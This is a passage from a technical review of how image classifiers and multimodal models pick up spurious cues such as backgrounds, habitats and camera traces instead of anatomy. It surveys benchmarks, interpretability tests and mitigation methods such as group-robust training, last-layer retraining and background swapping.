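An explanation can highlight the right body part and still be wrong about why it mattered. Many classifiers designed to be explainable summarize each part of the animal separately, then report which part supported the answer. Their designers assume that a summary taken at the legs describes the legs. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on several large pretrained networks, including Meta's DINOv3, which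 was trained on unlabelled photographs.

DINOv3 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and describes each one with a list of numbers. In every layer, a process called attention mixes information from the other squares into each square's numbers. By the last layer, the numbers for a zebra's hoof may also describe its neck. The test measures this leakage with photographs of birds and faces that people have labelled with attributes such as wing colour or a smile.

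1. A separate model divides each bird or face into parts.
2. The network produces one summary for each part.
3. For each part, a simple linear model learns to predict attributes from all over the body, using only that part's summary.
4. The researchers compare how well the right part and the wrong parts predict each attribute.

The result is called part specificity:

PS = mAP from the matching parts − mAP from the other parts

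averaged over the body parts. Here mAP is mean average precision, the ranking measure used for the horse classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wing summary predicts wing attributes with an mAP of 0.50 and the other summaries average 0.48, the part specificity for wings is 0.02.

A low value could occur even without leakage, because one body part can predict another. A crow's head, for example, is a good guide to the colour of its wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore made the summaries in two ways. In late masking, the network processes the whole picture, and the researchers then average its numbers within each part. In early masking, they cut the attention links between parts in every layer, so each summary depends only on the squares inside that part. Early masking removes the leakage but keeps the natural correlations between parts.

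| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing squares | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking in DINOv3, the wrong part of a bird predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part, scoring only 0.019 lower on average. On faces the gap was 0.036. Early masking raised this gap, called part specificity, to 0.070 for birds and 0.266 for faces. The bird figure probably stays low because colours on different parts of a bird are correlated. For MAE on birds, the two kinds of masking differ by only 0.007, so the evidence of leakage there is weak.

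These figures measure what the summaries encode, and a classifier might not use the leaked information. But somebody who reads "because of the legs" can't tell whether it does. Suppose the number stored at a zebra's legs is

ℓ = 0.2 × L + 0.8 × S

where L is 1 if the animal has a zebra's legs and S is 1 if its flank has stripes. The classifier reads only ℓ and answers "zebra" if it is above 0.5. Its explanation always highlights the legs. Yet if we replaced the legs with fins, ℓ would be 0.8 and the answer would still be "zebra", while painting out the flank's stripes would lower ℓ to 0.2 and change the answer to "salmon". The explanation correctly identifies where the classifier reads its evidence but misleads the user about which part of the animal determines the answer.

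Early masking makes an explanation such as "because of the legs" much more trustworthy, but it reduced accuracy and speed in a system built by Aniraj and colleagues. The mAP for attributes fell from 72.0% to 63.5% on faces, but only from 34.7% to 34.2% on birds. Adding the scores from the unmasked first stage raised these figures to 73.9% and 36.3%, the best results in the comparison, but it also brought back the leaked information, so the combined answer no longer depended only on isolated parts. The two-stage system also processed fewer than half as many pictures per second.

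### Predicting named attributes first

The explanations from a concept bottleneck model are named attributes rather than image regions. The model first predicts attributes such as "stripes", "legs", "hooves", "scales" and "fins", then chooses the label from those predictions alone. A user can inspect the predictions and correct mistakes. Since "water" is not on the list, the classifier seems guaranteed to use anatomy.

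How much it guarantees depends partly on what the first stage passes to the second. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes soft models, which pass on probabilities, from hard models, which pass on only yes or no. Suppose a soft model gives "legs" a probability of 0.91 for animals on grass and 0.97 for animals in water. Both indicate legs, but the second stage could learn to treat the difference as evidence of water. Park cites earlier research showing that attributes can carry extra information about the label this way when developers train both stages together.

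A hard model closes this route but is sometimes less accurate. In Park's tests, a soft model correctly labelled 39.3% of the pictures in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, and a hard model 38.0%. On bird species the figures were 67.5% and 67.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Even a yes-or-no prediction about a body part can depend on the wrong part of the picture. Aniraj and colleagues cite evidence that features outside the bill can heavily influence the prediction "has a black bill". The problem would be severe for zebras and salmon, because every animal with legs in the training photographs also has stripes. A stripe detector labelled "legs" would make no mistakes on those photographs, but it would wrongly detect legs on a lionfish, which has stripes and no legs.

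Park's own model links the attributes deliberately. It assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden profiles, or typical combinations of attributes. When a user corrects an attribute, Bayes' rule updates the profiles:

new weight of a profile ∝ old weight × P(corrected attribute | profile)

The model then updates its other attributes to match. On bird species, this raised accuracy to 72.4%, and users' corrections improved its answers more than those of the other models Park tested.

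The same links can mislead when the animal is unusual. Suppose a model has a fish profile and a horse profile with equal weights. The fish profile gives fins a probability of 90% and scales 95%, while the horse profile gives them 10% and 5%. A user looking at a dolphin correctly tells the model that it has fins. The weight of the fish profile rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of scales rises from 50% to 86%, although dolphins have no scales. The update is reasonable given what the model has learned, because most finned animals in the training photographs had scales. But the probability of scales now reflects what usually accompanies fins and may have little to do with the skin in the photograph.

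### Counting the legs of altered animals

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so testers can ask them about anatomy directly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 familiar animals, giving 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Five then-leading models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time on average. The same models had made no mistakes on a smaller set of unaltered pictures, which included animals, logos and flags.

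The models' image-processing networks did encode the number of legs. A simple probe read it from their activity with 95.26% accuracy, although it might also have detected traces of the editing. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% across the whole benchmark, which includes animals, logos, flags, game boards and other pictures. This suggests that an answer about anatomy can depend on the setting, although the object may simply be easier to examine without a background.

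Newer models do much better on this benchmark. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (November 2026) reported scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model reached 91.1% after they edited its weights to add a counting procedure and a finer view of the picture. They had developed this edit using other questions from the same benchmark. The scores come from 128 questions about all the kinds of picture, so they don't show how well the models count legs.

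*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested body parts and other features more broadly, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The alterations included a parrot with four legs and a gecko with one. Sixteen models, with extended reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, so accuracy on normal animals is weak evidence that a model counts.

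When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They gave the usual number more often when parts were removed (64–67% of pictures) than when parts were added (22–36%). Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the species from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

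The models may be able to count but still default to what they know about the species. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models worked examples, such as a five-legged dog with the correct answer, before asking about another animal. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on altered animals by 32.6 points for one version of Qwen3-VL and 29.4 for a larger one. Accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7.0 and 6.3 points, which suggests that these models count less reliably than they recall. Vo and colleagues had found that such examples did not help, but they tested older models without the same balanced sets of examples.

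A model that calls an animal a zebra and gives "it has four legs" as the reason may have recognised the zebra first and inferred the legs from that. Nearly every zebra has four legs, so the model could give this reason without examining them. The counting tests show that the models' statements about legs are poor evidence that they used legs to identify the animal, but not that they ignore legs. The tests didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

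### Testing for a zoologist's use of anatomy

A zoologist uses several body features together and knows which of them can vary. A zebra that has lost a leg is still a zebra. A good test would therefore require both the species and the feature as answers, and change one feature at a time.

| Picture | Species | Answer about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra with one leg removed | zebra | three legs |
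| Zebra with its stripes painted out | zebra | no stripes |
| Salmon with stripes painted on | salmon | stripes, no legs |
| Zebra with fins in place of legs | neither, or unsure | fins, no legs |
| Dolphin | neither | fins, no scales |

The first picture can reveal two faults. A model that answers "zebra" and "four legs" has probably supplied the number from memory. If it counts three legs but no longer answers "zebra", it gives the leg count too much weight. The striped salmon would reveal a stripe detector even if it had been labelled as something else. Each edit also needs a control edit of similar size, such as repainting a patch of grass. Photographs of the rare zebras born with spots would need no editing.

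The last two pictures need a third answer besides "zebra" and "salmon". Miao and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar animals by measuring how far the classifier's internal activity for a picture lay from the average for each known species. Seven of ten species left out of training, including lions and pangolins, were further away than any known species. Eland were not, probably because they resemble other antelopes. A horse might be mistaken for a zebra for the same reason, so the test should include close relatives as well as very different animals.

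Explanations need a separate check. If an explanation attributes the model's answer to the legs, changing only the legs should change the reported leg evidence, and painting out the stripes should not. The leg summary in the earlier example would fail, because painting out the flank changes ℓ four times as much as replacing the legs. A model that passes every row of the table could still fail this check. It would label unusual animals correctly, but users could not rely on its explanations of which body part produced the labels.

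## Do large pretrained models still depend on the background?

Most developers would now start a zebra and salmon classifier from a pretrained encoder, a large network that has already learned from a broad collection of pictures. The classifier would use the encoder's features, the list of numbers it produces for each photograph. Most of the networks in the earlier experiments learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, whereas the encoder CLIP learned from 400 million.

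Large pretrained models may depend less on habitat, partly because their huge training collections contain many exceptions. If 2% of zebra photographs show the animal in water, 5,000 photographs include 100 of these exceptions, and a million include 20,000. In the earlier calculation based on description length, the anatomy rule became preferable to the habitat rule after only about 7,100 photographs.

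However, a larger collection can have the same proportions as a small one, in which case water still favours salmon by 49 to 1. Web pictures also come with captions, which describe places as well as animals. An encoder trained to match a picture to "salmon leaping up a waterfall" benefits from recording the waterfall. More data could therefore teach it more about both the fish and the water.

### Two ways to train an encoder

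CLIP, from OpenAI, consists of one network for pictures and one for text. Training adjusts both until a picture's features resemble those of its own caption more than those of other captions. A user can then classify a photograph without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a salmon". The model picks the phrase whose features have the higher cosine similarity to the photograph's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

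Meta trained DINOv2 without text, on 142 million pictures. It learned to produce similar features for differently cropped, recoloured and distorted versions of the same picture. To get labels from it, a developer adds a classifier, often a linear one that takes a weighted sum of the features. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) argue in *How many labels do you need?* that this training teaches the network to ignore surface conditions such as the colour of the water. Recolouring does encourage the network to ignore colour. But two crops of one salmon photograph will often both contain the river, so the river can still help the network match them.

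### CLIP on land birds and water birds

The Waterbirds test, which uses pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is a useful check on CLIP because CLIP can label the pictures without learning from the biased training set. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP and a version they had trained at Apple.

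| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Apple's CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |

Both kinds of bird were harder to recognise in the wrong habitat. A bias toward answering "landbird" in unclear cases could not explain this, because it would help with landbirds on water, so the background must have affected the answers. The effect was much larger in Apple's version, although the two versions share a training method. When the Apple researchers changed how the network combines parts of the picture and started training from other pretrained networks, the drops shrank to 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds.

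Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a CLIP model trained on the open LAION dataset and SigLIP 2, a newer encoder that also learned from captions. They used each zero-shot and then with a linear classifier trained on Waterbirds pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear classifier, 5% of training birds in the wrong habitat | Linear classifier, no training birds in the wrong habitat |
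|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 21.9% |

Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so neither encoder did well zero-shot on its worst group, and the newer one was no better. The last column is the most worrying for a developer whose photographs show every zebra on land and every salmon in water, because adding a classifier trained on such photographs cut worst-group accuracy by more than half. Accuracy rose when the classifier's training photographs included a few exceptions.

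In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) also found that CLIP's text labels were less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on its features. In one test, a linear classifier detected melanoma from the features of a CLIP model for skin images. Adding a red tint to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The encoder's features included information about redness, and the classifier learned in training to treat redness as evidence against melanoma.

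Zaazou and Thomas suggest that caption-trained encoders are prone to background errors because they store a scene almost as a sum of its parts. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes and compared each scene's features with those of the object alone (v_a) and the background alone (v_b):

S = cos(v_scene, v_a + v_b)

SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82 and DINOv2 0.66. A high score doesn't prove that the features include the background, because an encoder that ignored the background entirely (v_scene = v_a) would still score √((1 + c)/2), where c is the similarity between the object's features and the background's. That is 0.71 if c is 0 and 0.87 if c is 0.5. Differences between encoders may also partly reflect differences in c. Accuracy on Waterbirds is better evidence.

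If a scene's features are roughly the sum of the features of its parts, though, a river could change the answer. Suppose the zebra in a photograph adds 0.30 to the score for "zebra" and 0.10 to the score for "salmon", while the river adds 0.05 and 0.20. The totals are 0.35 and 0.30, so the classifier answers "zebra". If the zebra is further away and adds only half as much, the totals are 0.20 and 0.25, and the answer becomes "salmon".

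### Animals photographed in unusual places

Birds pasted onto backgrounds can look odd, so natural photographs are a useful second test. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs covering 45 kinds of animal. It shows each animal in a common setting and in a plausible but unusual one, such as polar bears on ice and on grass.

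Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, analysed the predictions of a CLIP model that divides each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The model mislabelled 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in unusual ones. Wang and colleagues found that the background cues in CounterAnimal affected CLIP models with different designs and training data, but had a limited effect on networks trained on ImageNet.

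That comparison is less damaging to CLIP than it seems, because the collection sorts its photographs into the two sets by CLIP's own accuracy. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two classifiers recognise zebras with these accuracies:

| Classifier | Grass | Water | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 60% |

A tester who looks for classifier A's worst background will choose water and compare it with grass. A drops by 30 points and classifier B by only 10. If the tester chose B's worst background, the figures would be reversed. Neither classifier depends more on the background overall. Wang and colleagues had a similar complaint about earlier tests, which researchers had usually designed around the mistakes of ImageNet networks. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has its own weak spots, but it is not a reliable way to tell which family of networks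 is more robust.

Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that the background causes most of the gap. They group similar patches of a picture, block the network's access to one group at a time, and measure how much the score falls. If the important patches for a wrong answer lie mainly outside the animal, they count the error as background-driven. By this measure, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in common settings and 7.26% in unusual ones. These errors are about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The flamingos also had different poses in the two sets.

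The 1.4-point figure is probably too low. If a network scores jaguar and cheetah almost equally, the grass might determine its answer, and the heat map would still mark mostly the cat. The full 14.5 points is probably too high, since the photographs differ in more than their backgrounds.

### Generated backgrounds and larger models

Image generators let experimenters choose the scene around an object without cutting and pasting. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes ImageNet-D, a test set in which a generator blends objects into unexpected places, as more realistic than test sets made from cut-out objects.

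Agarwal and colleagues built a larger collection, COVAR, by taking 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet categories and using an image editor to place every object in 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. The same CLIP model was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the edited pictures than on the originals. Accuracy barely fell for three categories but dropped by more than 50 points for three others. As in the cut-and-paste tests by Xiao and colleagues, some of this loss may come from the editing itself, because the original pictures were unedited.

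COVAR also includes versions with smaller objects. The table shows three sizes of CLIP trained on the same LAION collection. The last two columns show each model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background.

| Model | Accuracy in new scenes | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures | The same, with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|
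| Large | 59.7% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| Huge | 60.2% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| Giant | 61.6% | 6.8% | 21.7% |

The bigger models were slightly more accurate than the smaller ones, but they made about as many background-driven errors when the object was at normal size. They did somewhat better when the object was small. Shrinking the object more than tripled these errors in every model, a far larger effect than any difference between the models. A distant zebra in a river is therefore a much harder test than a close one.

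The size of the squares a network divides the picture into may matter more than the size of the network. Two CLIP models trained on another collection had almost the same accuracy in new scenes, 55.8% with 32-pixel squares and 55.7% with 16-pixel squares. The model with larger squares made background-driven errors on 10.4% of all pictures, compared with 6.3% for the other. Larger squares also produce coarser heat maps, which may spill over the edge of the object, so part of this difference could come from the measurement.

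Dreyer and colleagues are more positive about larger models. They split CLIP's features into thousands of components and estimated how much each contributed to a label's score. They then looked for pictures of something else in which a component contributed far more than it usually did for that label. This produced over 220 failure cases of four kinds, only one of which was a spurious visual correlation. The others were words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat") and writing in the picture. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at ranking true examples of a category above the misleading pictures. Wang and colleagues likewise found that more parameters and better training data helped on CounterAnimal.

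These results are compatible with COVAR's. A larger model can recognise a zebra more reliably, and so rank it above an empty savannah, without giving the savannah any less weight. Scale has reduced the total number of mistakes, but there is less evidence that it has reduced reliance on the background.

### Fish on twenty reefs

Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi tested whether encoders could tell if an underwater picture contains a fish, a task closer to recognizing salmon. They used 39,766 pictures from 20 habitats on the Great Barrier Reef, and tested on each habitat after training on the other 19. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to pictures with and without fish.

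| Encoder | Training on the fish pictures | Average score on unseen habitats |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | linear classifier only | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | whole network | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 | small adjustment inside the network | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | whole network | 0.63 |
| CLIP | linear classifier only | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50 | linear classifier only | 0.56 |

EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2 with a linear classifier had the best average score, but its lead over the retrained EfficientNet was not statistically significant. DINOv2's scores ranged from 0.23 to 1.00 across habitats, excluding one with no empty pictures to test.

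To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers took 250 pictures from five habitats and measured how their features clustered. The silhouette score of a picture is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other pictures in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. The researchers calculated the average twice, first grouping the pictures by whether a fish was present and then by habitat.

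| Network | Grouped by fish or no fish | Grouped by habitat |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, with the small adjustment | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, wholly retrained | 0.17 | 0.62 |

DINOv2's features separated pictures mainly by whether they contained a fish, and ResNet-50's mainly by place. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi conclude that DINOv2 had learned what a fish looks like in any habitat, while ResNet-50 relied on background cues such as the colour of the seabed. Their conclusion about DINOv2 is a little too strong. They describe habitats as fully mixed in its features, but its habitat score of 0.26 is higher than the 0.17 that they call weak separation in ResNet-50.

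Silhouette scores measure what a network encodes, so the second conclusion does not follow from them. Suppose a network has two features. The first is +5 on one reef and −5 on another, and the second is +1 with a fish and −1 without. If all four combinations are equally common, the silhouette score is 0.90 for habitat and 0.18 for fish, a pattern much like ResNet-50's. Yet a classifier that uses only the second feature can always tell whether a fish is present without relying on habitat.

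The accuracy figures are a further reason for caution, because the two networks in the silhouette comparison scored almost the same on unseen habitats (0.64 and 0.63). If ResNet-50 had depended heavily on habitat and DINOv2 had not, we would expect a larger difference. Replacing the reef behind the same fish would directly test how much each network depends on habitat.

DINOv2's advantage was clearer on a collection of 20 marine species. The researchers averaged the features of each species' labelled pictures and assigned each test picture to the species with the nearest average. DINOv2 scored 0.84, EfficientNet 0.60 and ResNet-50 0.39, all with encoders that had not changed during training on the reef pictures. Telling species apart needs more detail than detecting a fish, so DINOv2's lead may reflect richer features and not just less attention to habitat.

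A few labelled pictures from the new site removed much of DINOv2's advantage over ResNet-50. With one labelled picture per category, a linear classifier on DINOv2 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.46, averaged over three new collections, compared with 0.35 on ResNet-50. With ten pictures per category the figures were 0.73 and 0.71, and with a hundred they were 0.85 and 0.84.

### Traces of the camera

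Some cues come from the camera or image software rather than from the animal or its surroundings. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces these leave in the pixels, such as the effects of compression, resizing and lens settings. These traces can predict a picture's subject. In a large web collection, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Photographs of zebras and salmon may differ in the same way if people photograph zebras from a distance with long lenses and salmon up close with phones. Cropping the river out of a salmon photograph would not remove such a cue.

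The researchers measured encoding and interference separately. For encoding, they trained a linear probe to read a property such as the amount of resizing from an encoder's features. For interference, they labelled each test picture by finding the pictures with the most similar features. In one condition, the test picture had the same processing as pictures of the right category, and in the other it had the same processing as pictures of the wrong ones. The difference in accuracy shows how much the processing affects the answer:

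Δ = |accuracy when it matches the right category − accuracy when it matches the wrong ones|

In one network, a probe identified the resizing 61.58% of the time, but the difference in accuracy was only 6.06 points. The network encoded the cue strongly, but its answers depended on it much less.

The probe result shows only that the features encode information about the camera. The difference in accuracy shows that a classifier relies on this information, but only for a classifier that compares all the features at once. A linear classifier trained on the same features could learn to ignore the camera or to depend on it more.

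Stojnić and colleagues also tested where the sensitivity comes from by giving each ImageNet category its own compression setting and varying how often its pictures used that setting. When more pictures used their category's setting, newly trained ResNet-50 networks encoded compression more clearly and their answers depended on it more. The networks also became better at encoding resizing and the make of camera, which the experimenters had not linked to the categories. Encoders in the DINO family were less sensitive than those trained with labels or captions, but they were still affected. DINO training matches two versions of the same photograph, and traces of the camera can help with this, as can a river that appears in both versions.

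### Current multimodal models

The newest widely used systems are multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. Nobody appears to have published a test of the latest ones on pictures of animals in habitats that don't match their anatomy. The closest tests cover other conflicts. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) collects 3,049 examples in which a picture contradicts general knowledge, such as by showing an object in an unusual colour. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) includes objects in unusual environments but mainly tests whether misleading text overrides what the picture shows.

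Older models did better on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures when the background was removed, which is some reason to expect a background effect here too.

A multimodal model can also describe a conflict image as "a zebra standing in a river", which includes both the animal and the habitat. Restricting it to "zebra" or "salmon" would force a choice, but a large, clear zebra would probably be too easy to reveal much. Small or blurred animals would be more informative, because background-driven errors rose sharply in COVAR when the objects shrank. Each animal would have to appear on both land and water at the same size and sharpness, so that a change in the answer could be attributed to the habitat rather than the poor view.

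## Can the intended cue be imposed when the photographs never separate the two?

A pretrained encoder usually records both the fish and the water, so a developer who wants a classifier to use the fish has to control how much weight the classifier gives each one. Labels can do this if the training photographs include a few conflict images. If there are none, every label fits both cues equally well, and the developer has to supply information beyond the labels.

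### Training on the worst group

Standard training reduces the average error, and 56 waterbirds on land barely affect an average over 4,795 pictures. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the Waterbirds collection, proposed reducing the error of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, g is one of the four combinations of bird and background, and L_g is the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in that group. In practice, group-robust training works like this:

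1. The developer labels every training photograph with its background as well as its bird.
2. The training procedure measures the loss in each group and gives more weight to groups where it is high.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss, then measures the groups again.
4. The developer stops training early, or adds a strong penalty on large weights, so that the network can't simply memorise the rare pictures.

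A network that has memorised all 56 waterbirds on land has almost no loss in any group, so group-robust training has nothing to improve. With ordinary settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. It reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% with early stopping. Under the same restrictions, standard training fell to 21.3% and 6.7%, because when a network can't fit every picture, the rare ones are the first it gets wrong.

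Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Even with the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest only 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an adjustment of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The adjustment is nearly eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

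### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a method that needs less computation. They train a network in the standard way, then replace its last layer and keep all the layers below it fixed. They train the new layer on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. To build this set, they keep every picture from the smallest group in the validation data and sample the same number from each of the other groups.

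On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% reported for group-robust training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify pictures similar to those in the training set.

The layers below had not changed, so they must already have contained the information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ordinary networks, with their original last layers, on images of birds on a plain grey background.

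| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, birds on land and water | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row was never trained on a bird in the wrong habitat, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the others did. The two-weight network behaves the same way. It labelled a zebra in water a salmon, but on a grey background only the anatomy part of the score, −0.1, is left, so it labels the animal a zebra. Refitting its two weights on equal numbers of all four combinations would set the habitat weight to 0 and the anatomy weight to 1.

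These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, which had probably taught them a good deal about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a digit above another image, like those on which earlier networks had ignored the vehicle. The new networks also relied only on the digit when it always matched the label. A new last layer could still identify the lower image if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much worse if it showed a car or truck. A hard anatomy cue may therefore be poorly encoded if an easy habitat cue always matches the label.

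The lower layers also limit how much a new last layer can change a preference. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures raised its choice of shape from 21.4% to 34.0% on the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. When the whole network was trained on the repainted pictures, the figure was 81%.

### When every photograph matches

Two developers could have the same photographs, in which every salmon is in water and every zebra is on land, but one wants to sort animals and the other wants to sort habitats. Their labels would differ only in name, so a training method that receives only the photographs and labels must give both developers the same classifier, and it can't be what both want. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

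Methods that depend on conflict images fail here, as expected. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed all the mismatched birds from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with standard training, but fell to 27.6% with group-robust training and 15.1% with last-layer retraining. It also fell, to 15.9%, with common ways of distorting and mixing the training pictures.

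The methods that do better all use information from outside the labels. It can come from edited pictures, masks that isolate the animal, a person who compares rival classifiers, or a rule about what the network may use internally.

### Editing the photographs

Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing conflict images.

1. A person divides each of 287 pictures into a 16 by 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the bird.
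2. A small network learns from these to find the bird in every other training picture.
3. The program cuts out each bird, and an image generator fills the hole.
4. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, sometimes after resizing, moving or rotating it.

Worst-group accuracy rose to about 92%, 13.1 points above an older method that used exact outlines of every bird. The quality of the filling mattered little, since filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too few squares did much more harm than marking too many, presumably because it left parts of the bird in the background.

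In photographs of salmon, an angler's fingers touch the fish, so some of the marked squares would contain both, and the fingers would move with the salmon onto every new background. The method would therefore separate salmon from water but not from fingers.

Zaazou and Thomas use edited pictures to change the encoder before anyone trains the final classifier. They paste one cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds and average the encoder's features for these pictures. The average keeps what the pictures share, which is mostly the bird. They then retrain the encoder so that the same bird on any background produces features close to that average a, using the loss

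1 − cos(features of the picture, a)

With this background-invariant pretraining, the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained only on birds in matching habitats rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2. As a control, training CLIP on the same edited pictures with ordinary labels gave 71.4%. Most of CLIP's improvement therefore came from the edited pictures, and the rest from how the method used them.

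They also tested the encoders on real photographs from CounterAnimal, which shows animals in common and unusual settings. They used two pairs of similar birds, brambling against bulbul and ptarmigan against prairie chicken, and made the background match the species in every training photograph. The pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points for both pairs. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't limited to cut-and-paste pictures, but accuracy can still be low. For SigLIP 2 with text labels and no trained classifier, accuracy on the worst group of bramblings and bulbuls rose from 36.3% to 56.7%, not far above guessing.

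The cut-outs don't have to show the exact categories that the classifier will sort. In a test with vehicles, pretraining without any trucks still raised worst-group accuracy on cars and trucks by 30 points. Fifty cut-out birds worked nearly as well as about 5,000, if each appeared on enough backgrounds. However, the pretrained encoder recognises backgrounds less well, so this method would be a poor choice for a survey that also records whether each zebra is in a river.

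### Masking everything else

A developer can also remove the background when the classifier is in use. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* describes a system that divides a picture into objects, turns everything except one object grey, enlarges that object and classifies it. The classifier does not need retraining. The system's accuracy reached 100% on one test set of cars with misleading backgrounds and came close to that on Waterbirds.

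The hard part is choosing which object to classify. A photograph of an angler might yield separate masks for a fish, a hand, a jacket and a river. One of the study's two selection scores picks the object for which the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability, so it requires knowing that label in advance. The researchers use this score to measure mask quality and don't propose it for practical use. The other score uses how uncertain several classifiers are about each object. It could pick the wrong object if the classifiers are more certain that a river means "salmon" than that a blurred body means "zebra".

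A simpler version of the same idea is to ask a multimodal model to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer tried this with Qwen3-VL, which then scored 70.6% on the worst Waterbirds group without any training on the birds. Its accuracy was much lower without the instruction.

### Competing classifiers and the tank story

Another approach is to train several classifiers that fit the labels in different ways, then choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier might rely on the animal and another on the ground, and a single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which one to keep.

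Their network has one shared body and two separate last layers, called heads. Both heads must label the training pictures correctly. The heads also receive a second set of pictures without labels, and training makes their answers on this set as independent as possible by reducing the mutual information

I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

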